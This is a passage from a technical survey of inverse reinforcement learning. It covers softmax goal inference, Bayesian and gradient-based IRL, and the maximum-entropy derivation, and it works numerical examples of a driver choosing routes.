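# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and softmax goal inference

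## The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, a rule that scores each step an agent takes, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that earns a high total score. IRL starts with recordings of an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Goal inference is a smaller, related problem in which the observer has a short list of goals the agent might have and estimates the probability of each.

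A colleague drives away from the office and turns right at a fork where left would have been the quicker way home. We might ask where she is going and choose from a few candidates, such as home or the gym. Or we might assume she is going home and ask what she cares about on the road, such as time or good lighting. The answer to this second question is a set of weights, one for each consideration, and there may be a great many considerations. Softmax goal inference is a standard method for the first question. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is the best-known method for the second. Both methods assume that better behaviour is exponentially more probable.

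*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides the field into methods that replicate behaviour directly and methods that learn its hidden objectives (an idea it traces to Kalman in 1964 and Russell in 1998). The argument for learning the objectives is that circumstances change. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of motorway driving, where a car that retraced an expert's recorded path would soon hit something because the traffic is different each time. The reward is also hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng say that they can drive but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well.

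### A driver at a fork

The usual framework is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. It has states, actions, transition probabilities for where each action leads, and a reward for each step. For the colleague's trip, the states are the fork, three roads, her home and the gym. She has three actions at the fork and two on each road, where she can drive home or to the gym.

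| Turn at the fork | Minutes to reach the road | From there to home | From there to the gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, High Street | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Right, ring road | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Straight on, river road | 4 | 6 | 9 |

A goal can be written as a simple reward function that gives minus one for every minute until the agent arrives. The reward functions for different goals then differ only in the place where the penalty stops. A path, or trajectory, is a sequence of states and actions from start to end, such as fork, right, ring road, home. A demonstration is a path that someone has observed the agent take. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

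Goal inference relies mainly on the optimal action value, $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the expected total reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. At the fork, the values of left, right and straight on are −6, −8 and −10 if the colleague is going home, and −9, −5 and −13 if she is going to the gym. Each action here has only one possible outcome, but the definition also covers actions with random outcomes. If a level crossing on the way from the High Street to her home delayed her by four minutes on one evening in four, the value of turning left for home would drop from −6 to −7.

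### Why the model needs noise

Suppose the colleague is perfectly rational and always takes the action with the highest value. She turns right. A driver bound for home would have turned left, so the probability of home falls to zero and only the gym remains. Then, on the ring road, she drives home. A driver bound for the gym would not have done that, so the probability of the gym falls to zero as well. Bayes' rule, which reweights each hypothesis by how well it predicted the observation, now requires dividing zero by zero. A single missed turning has made the inference fail, and people often miss turnings. The abstract of *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes real driving data as "inherently noisy and imperfect".

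The standard repair is to make good actions likely instead of certain. A softmax policy, also called Boltzmann-rational, chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,b))}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. The number $\beta$ (beta) sets how deterministic the choice is. For a driver bound for home, the formula gives these probabilities at the fork:

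| Beta | Left (6 min) | Right (8 min) | Straight on (10 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |

When beta is zero, the driver picks a route at random. As beta grows, she gets closer to perfectly rational but always has some chance of choosing a worse route. She makes small mistakes more often than large ones, because each extra minute divides the odds of a route by $e^{\beta}$, about 2.7 when beta is 1. Her choice probabilities depend only on beta times the differences in value between routes. Measuring the trip in seconds instead of minutes and dividing beta by 60 would leave them unchanged, so we cannot infer beta and the scale of her rewards separately from her choices.

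Beta also determines how much an observer can infer from one turn. With beta at 1, a right turn is about eight times as probable for a driver going to the gym as for one going home. With beta at 5, it is about 22,000 times as probable. With beta at 0, it is equally probable for both drivers, so the observer learns nothing from it. An analyst who sets beta too high will be too confident about a driver's goal after seeing a mistaken turn.

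The same device lets us infer weights from imperfect demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a model with noise of this sort gives some probability to any set of demonstrations, even one that is not perfectly optimal for any non-trivial reward. The model treats departures from the optimum as random mistakes, an assumption that can be wrong. If the colleague turned right to avoid roadworks that the model leaves out, her sensible choice will be counted as a mistake.

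### Rewards as weighted sums

To ask what she cares about, we need a reward with adjustable parts. The common choice is a weighted sum of features, where a feature is some measurable property of a step:

$$r(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

The analyst chooses the $k$ features $\phi_i$ and estimates their weights $w_i$, collectively written $w$, from the data. For the trip home, the features might be minutes of driving and kilometres of lit road. The totals are 6 minutes and 4 km by the High Street, 8 minutes and 2 km by the ring road, and 10 minutes and 0 km by the river road.

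An agent's feature expectations are the totals of each feature along a path, averaged over the paths it takes. A driver who takes the High Street half the time and the ring road the other half has feature expectations of 7 minutes and 3 lit kilometres. Because the reward is linear in the features, her expected total reward depends only on these two numbers and the weights. With weights of −1 per minute and +0.5 per lit kilometre, it is −7 + 1.5 = −5.5.

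### The all-zero reward

The modern form of the inverse problem comes from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They take an MDP without its reward, assume the given behaviour is optimal, and ask which reward functions would make it optimal. The condition is simple for rewards that depend only on the state, and Oh derives it in a few lines in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In every state, the agent's action must lead to next states whose expected value under the agent's policy is at least as high as that of the next states any other action would lead to. These values are linear in the reward, so the condition is a set of linear inequalities.

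If every reward is zero, all the values are zero, so each inequality in the optimality condition becomes 0 ≥ 0 and holds whatever the agent did. The all-zero reward therefore makes every behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy, and more data do not remove it. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Russell had already observed in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward.

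Ruling out the zero reward still leaves many rewards that explain the same behaviour. Suppose the colleague turns left onto the lit High Street every evening. She may dislike driving time, or she may like lit roads and not care about time. Both rewards fit everything she has done so far. If the council then opens a faster, unlit bypass, she would take it under the first reward but stay on the High Street under the second. Ng and Russell (2000) proposed preferring the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, but this is only a heuristic. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) still starts from the same difficulty, that many rewards fit the old setting but may have different optimal policies in a new one. Some differences between rewards, such as those due to potential shaping, never change the optimal policy, but many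 others do.

Modelling the driver's choices as noisy, with a softmax, can rule out the all-zero reward. Under that reward, the model predicts that she will choose each of the three roads with equal probability, so the prediction soon fails if she turns left nine evenings in ten. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes this point about constant rewards in general, which can rationalise any behaviour in the classical problem but not in the maximum-entropy one. The softmax does not, however, distinguish the driver who dislikes driving time from the one who likes street lamps.

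### Matching the features

Abbeel and Ng found a way to live with the ambiguity. They gave up on recovering the true reward and asked only for a policy that does as well as the expert by the expert's own lights, whatever those are. They assume that the true reward is linear in known features, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most one. They also use a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below one that shrinks rewards the further off they are. Write $\mu_E$ for the expert's feature expectations and $\mu(\pi)$ for those of a learned policy $\pi$. If the distance between the two vectors is at most $\varepsilon$, then for every permitted set of weights

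$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The left side is the gap between the two policies' total rewards. The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second uses the limit on the weights. The guarantee does not require knowing $w$. If the features match exactly, the two policies perform equally well under every linear reward, including the true one. If the true reward is only roughly linear in the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error.

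In each round, their algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops once no weights give the expert a margin above $\varepsilon$. Each round requires solving a complete planning problem, and much of the ingenuity in later methods went into this inner loop. At the end, the user can inspect the collection and pick one policy, or mix several by choosing among them at random, with set probabilities, at the start of each trip.

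Abbeel and Ng proved polynomial bounds on the number of rounds and the number of demonstrations needed, but these bounds are very conservative. One of their tests used a 128 by 128 grid with 64 features, $\gamma = 0.99$, and moves that failed 30 per cent of the time. By my arithmetic, their bound requires about 100,000 demonstrations there to come within a tenth of the maximum possible reward with 95 per cent confidence. In the experiment, a few demonstrations were enough to get close to the expert's performance.

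They also drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, from "nice" to "nasty" (hitting as many other cars as possible), and had the algorithm imitate each. It appeared to reproduce all five, but they could judge this only by eye because there was no true reward to check against, and they chose among the candidate policies by inspection. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the nice driver and +0.234 for the nasty one. These signs are sensible, but the theory guarantees only the policy's performance, not that the weights are right.

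Matching feature averages also leaves the policy ambiguous. Suppose the colleague turns right at the fork every evening, averaging 8 minutes and 2 km of lit road. A second driver tosses a coin each evening between the High Street and the river road, and his averages are the same. The two do equally well under every reward linear in these features, as guaranteed, yet they never take the same road. The second driver's policy is useless for predicting what the colleague will do tomorrow, because it gives her right turn a probability of zero. Infinitely many policies match her averages, since a driver can turn right with any probability and split the remaining evenings equally between the other two roads. *MEReQ* (2024), which describes a method for learning from human interventions, lists both this ambiguity, that different policies can share feature counts, and the older one, that several rewards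 can share an optimal policy. The maximum-entropy method chooses the most random of the matching distributions, which here gives each road a probability of one third.

The set of hypotheses, the likelihood and the form of the answer all changed as the field moved from short lists of goals to very large reward functions. For the colleague, the hypotheses might be two destinations or every possible pair of weights. The likelihood is the formula for how probable her behaviour would be if a given hypothesis were true. The softmax at the fork is one such formula, and a rule that scores whole routes may give different probabilities. Goal inference produces a posterior, a probability for every candidate, so an observer can see when the evidence is weak. Maximum-entropy methods normally return a single best estimate. Bayesian IRL keeps the full posterior over reward functions, but Gleave and Toyer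 reported in 2022 that it had worked only in relatively simple environments, such as small MDPs with discrete states.

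## Softmax likelihoods for goals and rewards, 2005 to 2009

Softmax goal inference developed in psychology as a theory of how people infer where someone is going by watching her move. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) proposed that an observer has a model of how goals lead to plans and plans to actions, and uses Bayes' rule to infer goals from actions. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe called this inverse planning. Within two years, other researchers applied almost the same formula to reward functions with a separate number for every state.

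Part of the inspiration came from studies of infants. Gergely, Csibra and colleagues showed infants a coloured circle that jumped over an obstacle to reach another object, and then moved the obstacle out of the way. The infants looked longer when the circle repeated its jump than when it went straight across, which suggests that they expected it to take the shortest path available. Infants who had seen the same jump with nothing in the way looked equally long at both paths. Baker and colleagues gave their model similar paths and got the same contrast. When the circle had jumped with nothing in the way, the model inferred that it was meant to pass through some point along the curve, because jumping was a poor way to reach the object. The model therefore no longer strongly predicted the straight path.

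### From a plan to a posterior

The fullest account comes from Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Their agents move around a maze drawn on a grid. A straight step costs 1, a diagonal step costs √2, standing still costs 1, and the costs stop when the agent reaches its goal. An observer who knows the maze infers the goal as follows:

1. Solve the planning problem for each candidate goal, which gives a value for every action in every square.
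2. Turn these values into action probabilities with a softmax.
3. For each goal, multiply together the probabilities of the actions the agent took.
4. Multiply each product by the prior probability of the goal, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

For actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ taken in states $s_1, \dots, s_T$, the result is

$$P(g \mid a_{1:T}, s_{1:T}) = \frac{P(g)\,\prod_{t} P(a_t \mid s_t, g)}{\sum_{g'} P(g')\,\prod_{t} P(a_t \mid s_t, g')}$$

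Step 2 normalises the probabilities separately in each square, so two routes with equal total reward can get different probabilities. The maximum-entropy method of 2008 was designed to remove this bias.

Consider a long corridor with goal A at the right-hand end and goal B at the left. Each step costs 1, beta is 1, and the observer starts with even odds. Suppose the agent wants A and is $d$ steps away. If it steps right and carries on, the trip costs $d$. If it steps left, the trip costs $d + 2$, because it has to walk back over the square it has just crossed. The optimal action values are therefore $-d$ and $-(d+2)$, and the softmax gives a step right the probability

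$$\frac{e^{-d}}{e^{-d} + e^{-(d+2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} = 0.881$$

The distance $d$ cancels, so the result is the same anywhere in the interior. For an agent that wants B, a step right has probability 0.119. After one step right, the observer's posterior for A is 0.881. A second step right raises it to 0.881² / (0.881² + 0.119²), or 0.982. Each step right multiplies the odds on A by about 7.4, and each step left divides them by the same factor, so a step away from the agent's goal lowers the posterior for that goal but doesn't rule it out.

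Ten steps right and ten steps left return the posterior to exactly one half, but neither goal explains the path well. An agent with no goal that chose each step by coin toss would be nearly 6,000 times as likely to produce that exact sequence as an agent heading for A or for B. Bayes' rule compares only the listed goals, so a posterior of one half doesn't show whether both fit the evidence or neither does.

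### Optimal values or noisy values

The corridor calculation used $Q^*$, which assumes that the agent will act optimally after the current step. But under the softmax model, the agent will also make mistakes at later steps. Should the plan allow for them?

The 2009 article says only that the softmax acts on the expected value of each action. The equations appear in an appendix to Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, the doctoral thesis that incorporates the study, and they use the values of the noisy policy. The value of a state is an average over the actions the agent might take there, weighted by its own softmax probabilities:

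$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))$$

The policy and the values depend on each other, so the algorithm updates each in turn until both stop changing. The papers of 2005 and 2007 also define values under the noisy policy. Baker's model is therefore a softmax over that policy's values rather than over $Q^*$.

To see how much difference this makes in a long corridor, let $c$ be the expected cost of getting one square closer to the goal, and let $p$ be the probability of a step in the right direction. The agent gains $2p - 1$ squares per step on average, so $c = 1/(2p-1)$. A right step and a wrong step now differ in value by $2c$ instead of 2, so $p = 1/(1 + e^{-2\beta c})$. Solving the two equations together gives the last column below.

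| Beta | Probability of a step towards the goal, optimal values | The same, noisy values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.824 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.917 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.984 |

An agent that expects to make mistakes later errs less often now, because it expects a longer way back from a wrong step. With beta at 1, two steps to the right would give a posterior of 0.992 for A instead of 0.982. The two definitions nearly agree once beta reaches 2, but they differ considerably at 0.5, where some of the models in the 2009 study fitted best. A beta fitted under one definition does not carry over to the other.

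### Goals that change and goals with stops

In the model described so far, the agent has one goal throughout, and any departure from the shortest path counts as noise. Baker and colleagues compared this fixed-goal model with two more complex models and a rule of thumb.

In the changing-goal model, the agent redraws its goal from the list with probability $\gamma$ after every step, and may draw the same goal again. Suppose the agent in the corridor takes five steps right, then two steps left. The fixed-goal model counts a net three steps right and gives A a probability of 0.998. With $\gamma$ at 0.25, the changing-goal model gives A only 0.105. Because the goal might have changed, the probability of A had reached only 0.978 before the turn, which was low enough for two steps left to reverse the inference. With $\gamma$ at 1, only the last step matters, so the model reduces to the rule of thumb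 that the likely goal is whatever the agent last moved towards, and A gets 0.119.

In the subgoal model, the agent may have to pass through a particular square on the way to its goal. This can explain almost any detour, since an observer could always posit a stop at each bend in the path, but the prior makes any particular subgoal unlikely. In the third 2009 experiment, the best-fitting model gave a prior probability of 0.6 to there being a subgoal, which could be any square on a 17 by 8 grid. Spreading that probability over the 136 squares gives odds of about 90 to 1 in favour of no subgoal over any particular subgoal. A small wobble in the path will not overcome those odds, but a long detour can, and so can several trips from different starting points that all pass through the same square.

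### How well the models matched human observers

The 2005 paper included a first experiment on this point. Sixteen people watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese from several starting places. In one condition the mouse took more or less direct paths, and in the other it always ran first to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box. After each run the observers judged which of two paths the mouse would take from a new starting place. The first run was the same in both conditions, and so were the judgements after it. Over the later runs, observers in the direct condition kept expecting the direct path, while those in the other condition grew more confident in the detour with every run, a gradual shift that a simple deduction would not produce.

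In the first of the 2009 experiments, 16 people from the MIT subject pool saw 99 short animations of "aliens" moving through a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high. The maze had three goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall that sometimes had a gap. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers averaged the ratings and compared them with each model's posterior.

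When an alien walked around a solid wall, people judged goals A and B about equally likely, because that was the shortest path to both. When the wall had a gap that led straight to B and the alien still walked around, people judged B less likely. Inverse planning gives the same result without a special rule, because the gap makes the path around the wall an inefficient way to reach B.

The second experiment showed another 16 people the longest version of each path and asked which goal the alien had in mind at some earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched complete trips to a single visible goal and predicted which of two paths the alien would take from a new starting place. For each model, the researchers repeatedly fitted the parameters to random samples of the judgements and measured the correlation on the judgements left out. The averages were:

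| Model | Experiment 1: present goal | Experiment 2: earlier goal | Experiment 3: future path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The changing-goal model performed best in the first two experiments and the subgoal model in the third. In Experiment 2, the fixed-goal and subgoal models did worse because they had to give the same final goal at every point on a path, while people's answers varied along it. In Experiment 3, the fixed-goal model did worse because it always predicted the direct path, and the changing-goal model did worse because it treated a regular stop as a series of arbitrary goal changes.

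Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, had already found the same ranking in the first two tasks. The best correlations for the fixed-goal, subgoal and changing-goal models were 0.83, 0.94 and 0.98 on present goals, and 0.60, 0.78 and 0.95 on earlier ones. The subgoal model's 0.78 on earlier goals is well above the 0.58 reported in 2009, so its exact score seems to depend on details of the implementation.

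A correlation of 0.97 does little to favour inverse planning over the rule of thumb, which reached 0.96 in the same experiment with no memory of the path. The two made the same predictions on most trials, so the useful evidence comes from the trials where they differed. In some mazes the alien had gone round a wall with a gap in it, and its latest steps pointed equally towards A and B. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because they remembered the long way round. The rule of thumb gave A and B about equal probability. If the alien then turned sharply towards B, people switched to B at once, whereas the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability. Only the changing-goal model matched people's judgments on both kinds of trial.

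Baker and colleagues also compared the models by how probable they made the animated paths, without using the human ratings. This overall probability is the denominator in Bayes' rule when comparing goals within one model. The changing-goal model did best in Experiments 1 and 2, with a log probability of −641.9 in the first against −651.6 for the subgoal model. The subgoal model did best in Experiment 3, with −236.5 against −294.3. In each experiment, people seem to have used the kind of goal that best explained what they saw, although this result rests on three sets of paths that the experimenters designed.

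The experiments tested a theory of how observers infer goals, and the results support it well for simple mazes. They are much weaker evidence that the inferred goals are correct, because the aliens had no goals beyond those the researchers had in mind when they drew the paths. The best-fitting beta describes how much noise the observers expected. For the winning models, it was 2.0 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Baker also cites evidence that people expect others to be more rational than those others really are. If so, a model that closely matches human judgements can also share their mistakes about the person observed.

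### From a list of goals to a space of rewards

A goal is a very restricted reward function. In the corridor example, the observer considered only two reward functions and gave every other one a prior probability of zero. Spreading the prior over all reward functions turns goal inference into inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) without changing the likelihood. Baker and colleagues saw this connection in 2005 but preferred short lists of goals, arguing that the desires people attribute to one another are more structured than the utility functions of ordinary IRL.

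In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took the other course. Their hypothesis is a vector $R$ with one reward for each state, so a problem with 1,000 states has a hypothesis space of 1,000 dimensions. They assume that the expert tries to maximise total reward and that its policy stays the same over time, which rules out a change of goal halfway. Each observed action then counts as independent evidence, and its probability is a softmax over $Q^*$. With $n$ observations, the posterior should be

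$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q^*(s_i,a_i,R))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\,Q^*(s_i,b,R))}$$

They write $\alpha$ for beta and describe it as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. The prior $P(R)$ can encode knowledge about the problem. A flat prior gives equal probability to all rewards within some limits. A Gaussian or Laplace prior suits problems in which most states have rewards near zero. For planning problems they suggest a U-shaped prior, with peaks at low and high rewards, because a few states are goals and the rest are not. This prior roughly separates goals from other states without requiring anyone to list the goals.

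In the printed formula, Ramachandran and Amir gather the denominators into a single normalising constant, which their proof about the sampler ignores. But the denominators depend on $R$, so they are not constant when the observer compares two rewards. Without them, the reward function that assigns the maximum reward to every state scores best under a flat prior, whatever the expert did, because it makes every $Q^*$ as large as possible. Keeping the denominators avoids this version of the earlier problem with constant rewards. It takes little extra computation, since each denominator is a sum over a few actions whose values the planner has already found.

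No one can write down this posterior's average directly, so the method draws samples from it. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, moves around a fine grid of reward vectors. At each step it

1. proposes a neighbouring reward vector at random;
2. works out the values of the current policy under the new rewards, which takes only linear algebra because the policy is fixed;
3. checks whether any action now beats the policy's own choice, and if so updates the policy, usually with a few rounds of planning from the old one;
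4. moves to the new vector with a probability that depends on how its posterior compares with the old one, and otherwise stays put.

In the long run the sampler visits each reward vector in proportion to its posterior probability.

For a given accuracy, the number of steps PolicyWalk needs provably grows no faster than the square of the number of states, if the prior is flat and its reward limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of states. Ramachandran and Amir call this no real restriction, because one can multiply the rewards back up afterwards without changing the optimal policy. But doing so changes the softmax probabilities unless beta changes too, just as measuring the colleague's trip in seconds changes her choice probabilities. With rewards of a fixed size and a fixed beta, the same bound grows exponentially with the number of states. The theorem covers the easy problems,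 in which the data can move the posterior only a limited distance from the prior.

The average reward function under the posterior is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. It can also be used to choose how to act on the expert's behalf. The value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so its expected value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. The best policy for an imitator who is uncertain about the reward is therefore the optimal policy for the average reward. For example, suppose an observer in the corridor assigns probability 0.6 to the agent wanting goal A and 0.4 to it wanting goal B, and an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal it wants. The imitator should then plan as if the reward were 0.6 at A and 0.4 at B.

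The experiments used randomly generated MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and rewards drawn from a Gaussian distribution. One simulated expert learned its policy by trial and error but was stopped before reaching the optimum, and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm did, and its policies lost less reward. In a problem with 16 states, the sampled rewards also lay close to the set of rewards that had produced the same behaviour. These results are encouraging, but every expert was simulated, and Ng and Russell's algorithm assumes an optimal expert, which neither of these was.

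### Gradients through the planner

In the same year, Gergely Neu and Csaba Szepesvári published *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, which looks for one good reward function instead of a posterior. Their method starts with a guess at the reward parameters, computes $Q^*$ and a softmax policy from it, and measures the squared difference between that policy and the expert's observed choices, giving more weight to states the expert visited often. It then changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the difference and recomputes $Q^*$ and the policy.

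For this it needs to know how $Q^*$ changes with the parameters, which looks difficult because $Q^*$ comes out of a planning algorithm. With a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the answer turns out to be simple. Let $F_i(s,a)$ be the expected total of feature $i$ if the agent takes action $a$ and acts optimally afterwards. As long as a small change in the weights leaves the optimal plan alone, $Q^*$ changes at the rate $F_i(s,a)$ when weight $w_i$ changes. If one fits by likelihood instead of squared difference, the gradient for a single observed action is

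$$\frac{\partial \log P(a \mid s)}{\partial w_i} = \beta\left[F_i(s,a) - \sum_b P(b \mid s)\,F_i(s,b)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the feature total that follows from what the agent did, minus the total the model expected.

For the colleague at the fork on her way home, the starting weights are −1 per minute and 0 per lit kilometre. With beta at 1, the model expects a trip of 6.30 minutes with 3.70 lit kilometres. She turns left, which takes 6 minutes and has 4 lit kilometres. The gradient is −0.30 for minutes and +0.30 for lit road, so the next estimate gives her a slightly stronger dislike of driving and a slight preference for lit road. The two adjustments are the same size because each extra minute on these three roads comes with one less lit kilometre, so we can't tell from her turn how much each motive mattered.

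Neu and Szepesvári identified two obstacles. First, $Q^*$ has a kink at weights where the optimal plan switches, so it has no single gradient there. They used subgradients, which remain usable at a kink. Second, many different weights give the same policy, so a plain gradient step can change the weights a lot but barely change the behaviour. They used natural gradients, which measure a step's size by its effect on the policy.

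In 2007, researchers could already search a continuous space of rewards, by sampling or by gradients, using a softmax to model behaviour. When Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum entropy the following year, they changed the likelihood.

### The cost of one plan per hypothesis

Every method in this family has to solve a planning problem before it can score a hypothesis. With three goals this hardly matters. Baker solved one MDP for each goal and noted that this was feasible only because the mazes were simple and the lists short. The number of plans depends on how the observer lays out the hypotheses:

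| Hypotheses | Plans needed |
|---|---|
| Three marked goals | 3 |
| Any square of a 17 by 9 maze as the goal | up to 153 |
| Two reward weights, ten values each | 100 |
| Six reward weights, ten values each | 1,000,000 |
| A separate reward for each of 153 squares, ten values each | 10¹⁵³ |

Computation grows in proportion to the number of candidate goals. Subgoals require less work than they appear to, because an agent with one stop on its way makes two ordinary trips. The maze has 23,409 ordered pairs of squares, but 153 plans cover every leg. A grid over rewards requires far more computation, since each additional weight multiplies the work by ten.

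A sampler avoids the grid's exponential growth in plans by evaluating only some of the rewards, and it computes about one plan per proposal. PolicyWalk makes each plan faster to compute by starting from the last policy, but it still has to check every action in every state after each move, and a sampler that takes small steps in a high-dimensional space needs many moves. A gradient method also plans once per step, but it usually needs fewer steps because the gradient gives the direction to move.

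Researchers have kept trying to reduce the computation each proposal requires. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still used PolicyWalk as its baseline, and reported that its own sampler scaled better on problems with discrete states. The sampler draws action values instead of rewards. Each step takes much less computation because getting rewards from action values requires only a subtraction at each state and action, whereas getting values from rewards requires planning.

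### A likelihood with more than one peak

With a softmax over $Q^*$, the log-likelihood is not guaranteed to be concave in the weights, so a gradient method can get stuck at a peak that is not the highest. When the log-likelihood is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never lies above the graph, any peak is the highest one, and gradient ascent will find it.

Suppose the colleague can stay at the office, which is worth 0 to her, or go out. Once outside, she can choose a noisy bar, worth $w$, or a quiet library, worth $-w$. The weight $w$ is positive if she likes noise and negative if she likes quiet. Since she will pick whichever place she prefers, the value of going out is the larger of $w$ and $-w$, which is $|w|$. With beta at 1, the probability that she goes out is

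$$P(\text{out} \mid w) = \frac{e^{|w|}}{e^{|w|} + 1}$$

This likelihood is 0.5 when $w$ is 0, and 0.881 when $w$ is 2 or −2. An observer who sees her leave learns that she probably cares about noise, but not whether she likes or dislikes it. Seeing her walk into the library would show which. Because the likelihood is lowest at zero and rises on both sides, a gradient method will return a positive $w$ (she loves noise) if it starts at 0.1 and a negative $w$ (she hates it) if it starts at −0.1.

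The same thing can happen whenever an action leaves a further choice open. For a fixed policy, the value of an action is linear in the weights. $Q^*$ is the maximum of these linear functions over all policies, so it is convex, bending upwards like $|w|$. The log-likelihood of an action is $\beta Q^*$ for that action minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which is also convex. The difference between two convex functions can have almost any shape. If there is only one way to continue after each action, $Q^*$ is linear and the log-likelihood is concave, but such a problem involves hardly any planning.

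Ramachandran and Amir describe the posterior in IRL as typically multimodal, so they prefer its mean to its highest peak. For the colleague who has just gone out, a prior that treats noise and quiet alike gives $w$ a posterior mean of zero. This mean is the right basis for choosing a place on her behalf, since nothing yet favours the bar over the library. But it is the worst description of what she wants, because someone indifferent to noise was the least likely to leave the office.

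## Maximum entropy over whole paths, 2008

Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and Dey changed the likelihood by giving a probability to each whole path instead of each action. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* keeps the weighted-sum reward and feature matching of Abbeel and Ng. Many distributions over paths can match the features, and the method uses the one with the highest entropy. When actions have deterministic outcomes and the observer sees complete paths, the new log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not global.

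### From matched features to path probabilities

Many distributions over paths can match the same feature averages, as the colleague's fork showed. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) give a more extreme case in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*. If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, a model could match both totals by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and drives in circles on that trip.

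The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes set out in 1957, picks the most spread-out distribution that satisfies the constraints. Write $\zeta$ for a path, $f(\zeta)$ for its feature totals and $\tilde f$ for the average totals in the demonstrations. The problem is then

$$\max_P\; -\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\,f(\zeta) = \tilde f, \quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) = 1$$

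To solve it, attach a Lagrange multiplier $w_i$ to each feature constraint and another, $\lambda$, to the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\zeta)$ to zero gives

$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + w \cdot f(\zeta) + \lambda = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(\zeta) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot f(\zeta))}{Z(w)}$$

The multipliers are the reward weights, and $w \cdot f(\zeta)$ is the total reward of the path. The partition function $Z(w)$ is the sum of $\exp(w \cdot f(\zeta))$ over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards have equal probabilities. The formula has no separate beta because the size of the weights determines how strongly the distribution favors high-reward paths.

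For a driver who averages 7 minutes and 3 lit kilometres on the way home, the solution gives the High Street a probability of 0.616, the ring road 0.268 and the river road 0.116. These probabilities reproduce both averages, and their entropy is 0.90, compared with 0.69 for an equal split between the High Street and the ring road. The river road gets some probability even if he has never used it, because his averages alone don't rule it out.

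In goal inference, researchers assumed an exponential likelihood because it was a convenient model of mistakes, whereas here it follows from the constraints. But the argument covers only what an observer should predict from the feature averages, and an observer often knows more. For the colleague who turns right every evening, the model still gives each road a probability of one third, however many right turns the observer has seen. The analyst can fix this only by adding a feature that distinguishes the ring road from a mixture of the other two.

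### Fitting the weights

The same weights also maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. Taking logarithms of the path formula and averaging over the observed paths gives

$$\ell(w) = w \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(w), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i} = \tilde f_i - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\,f_i(\zeta)$$

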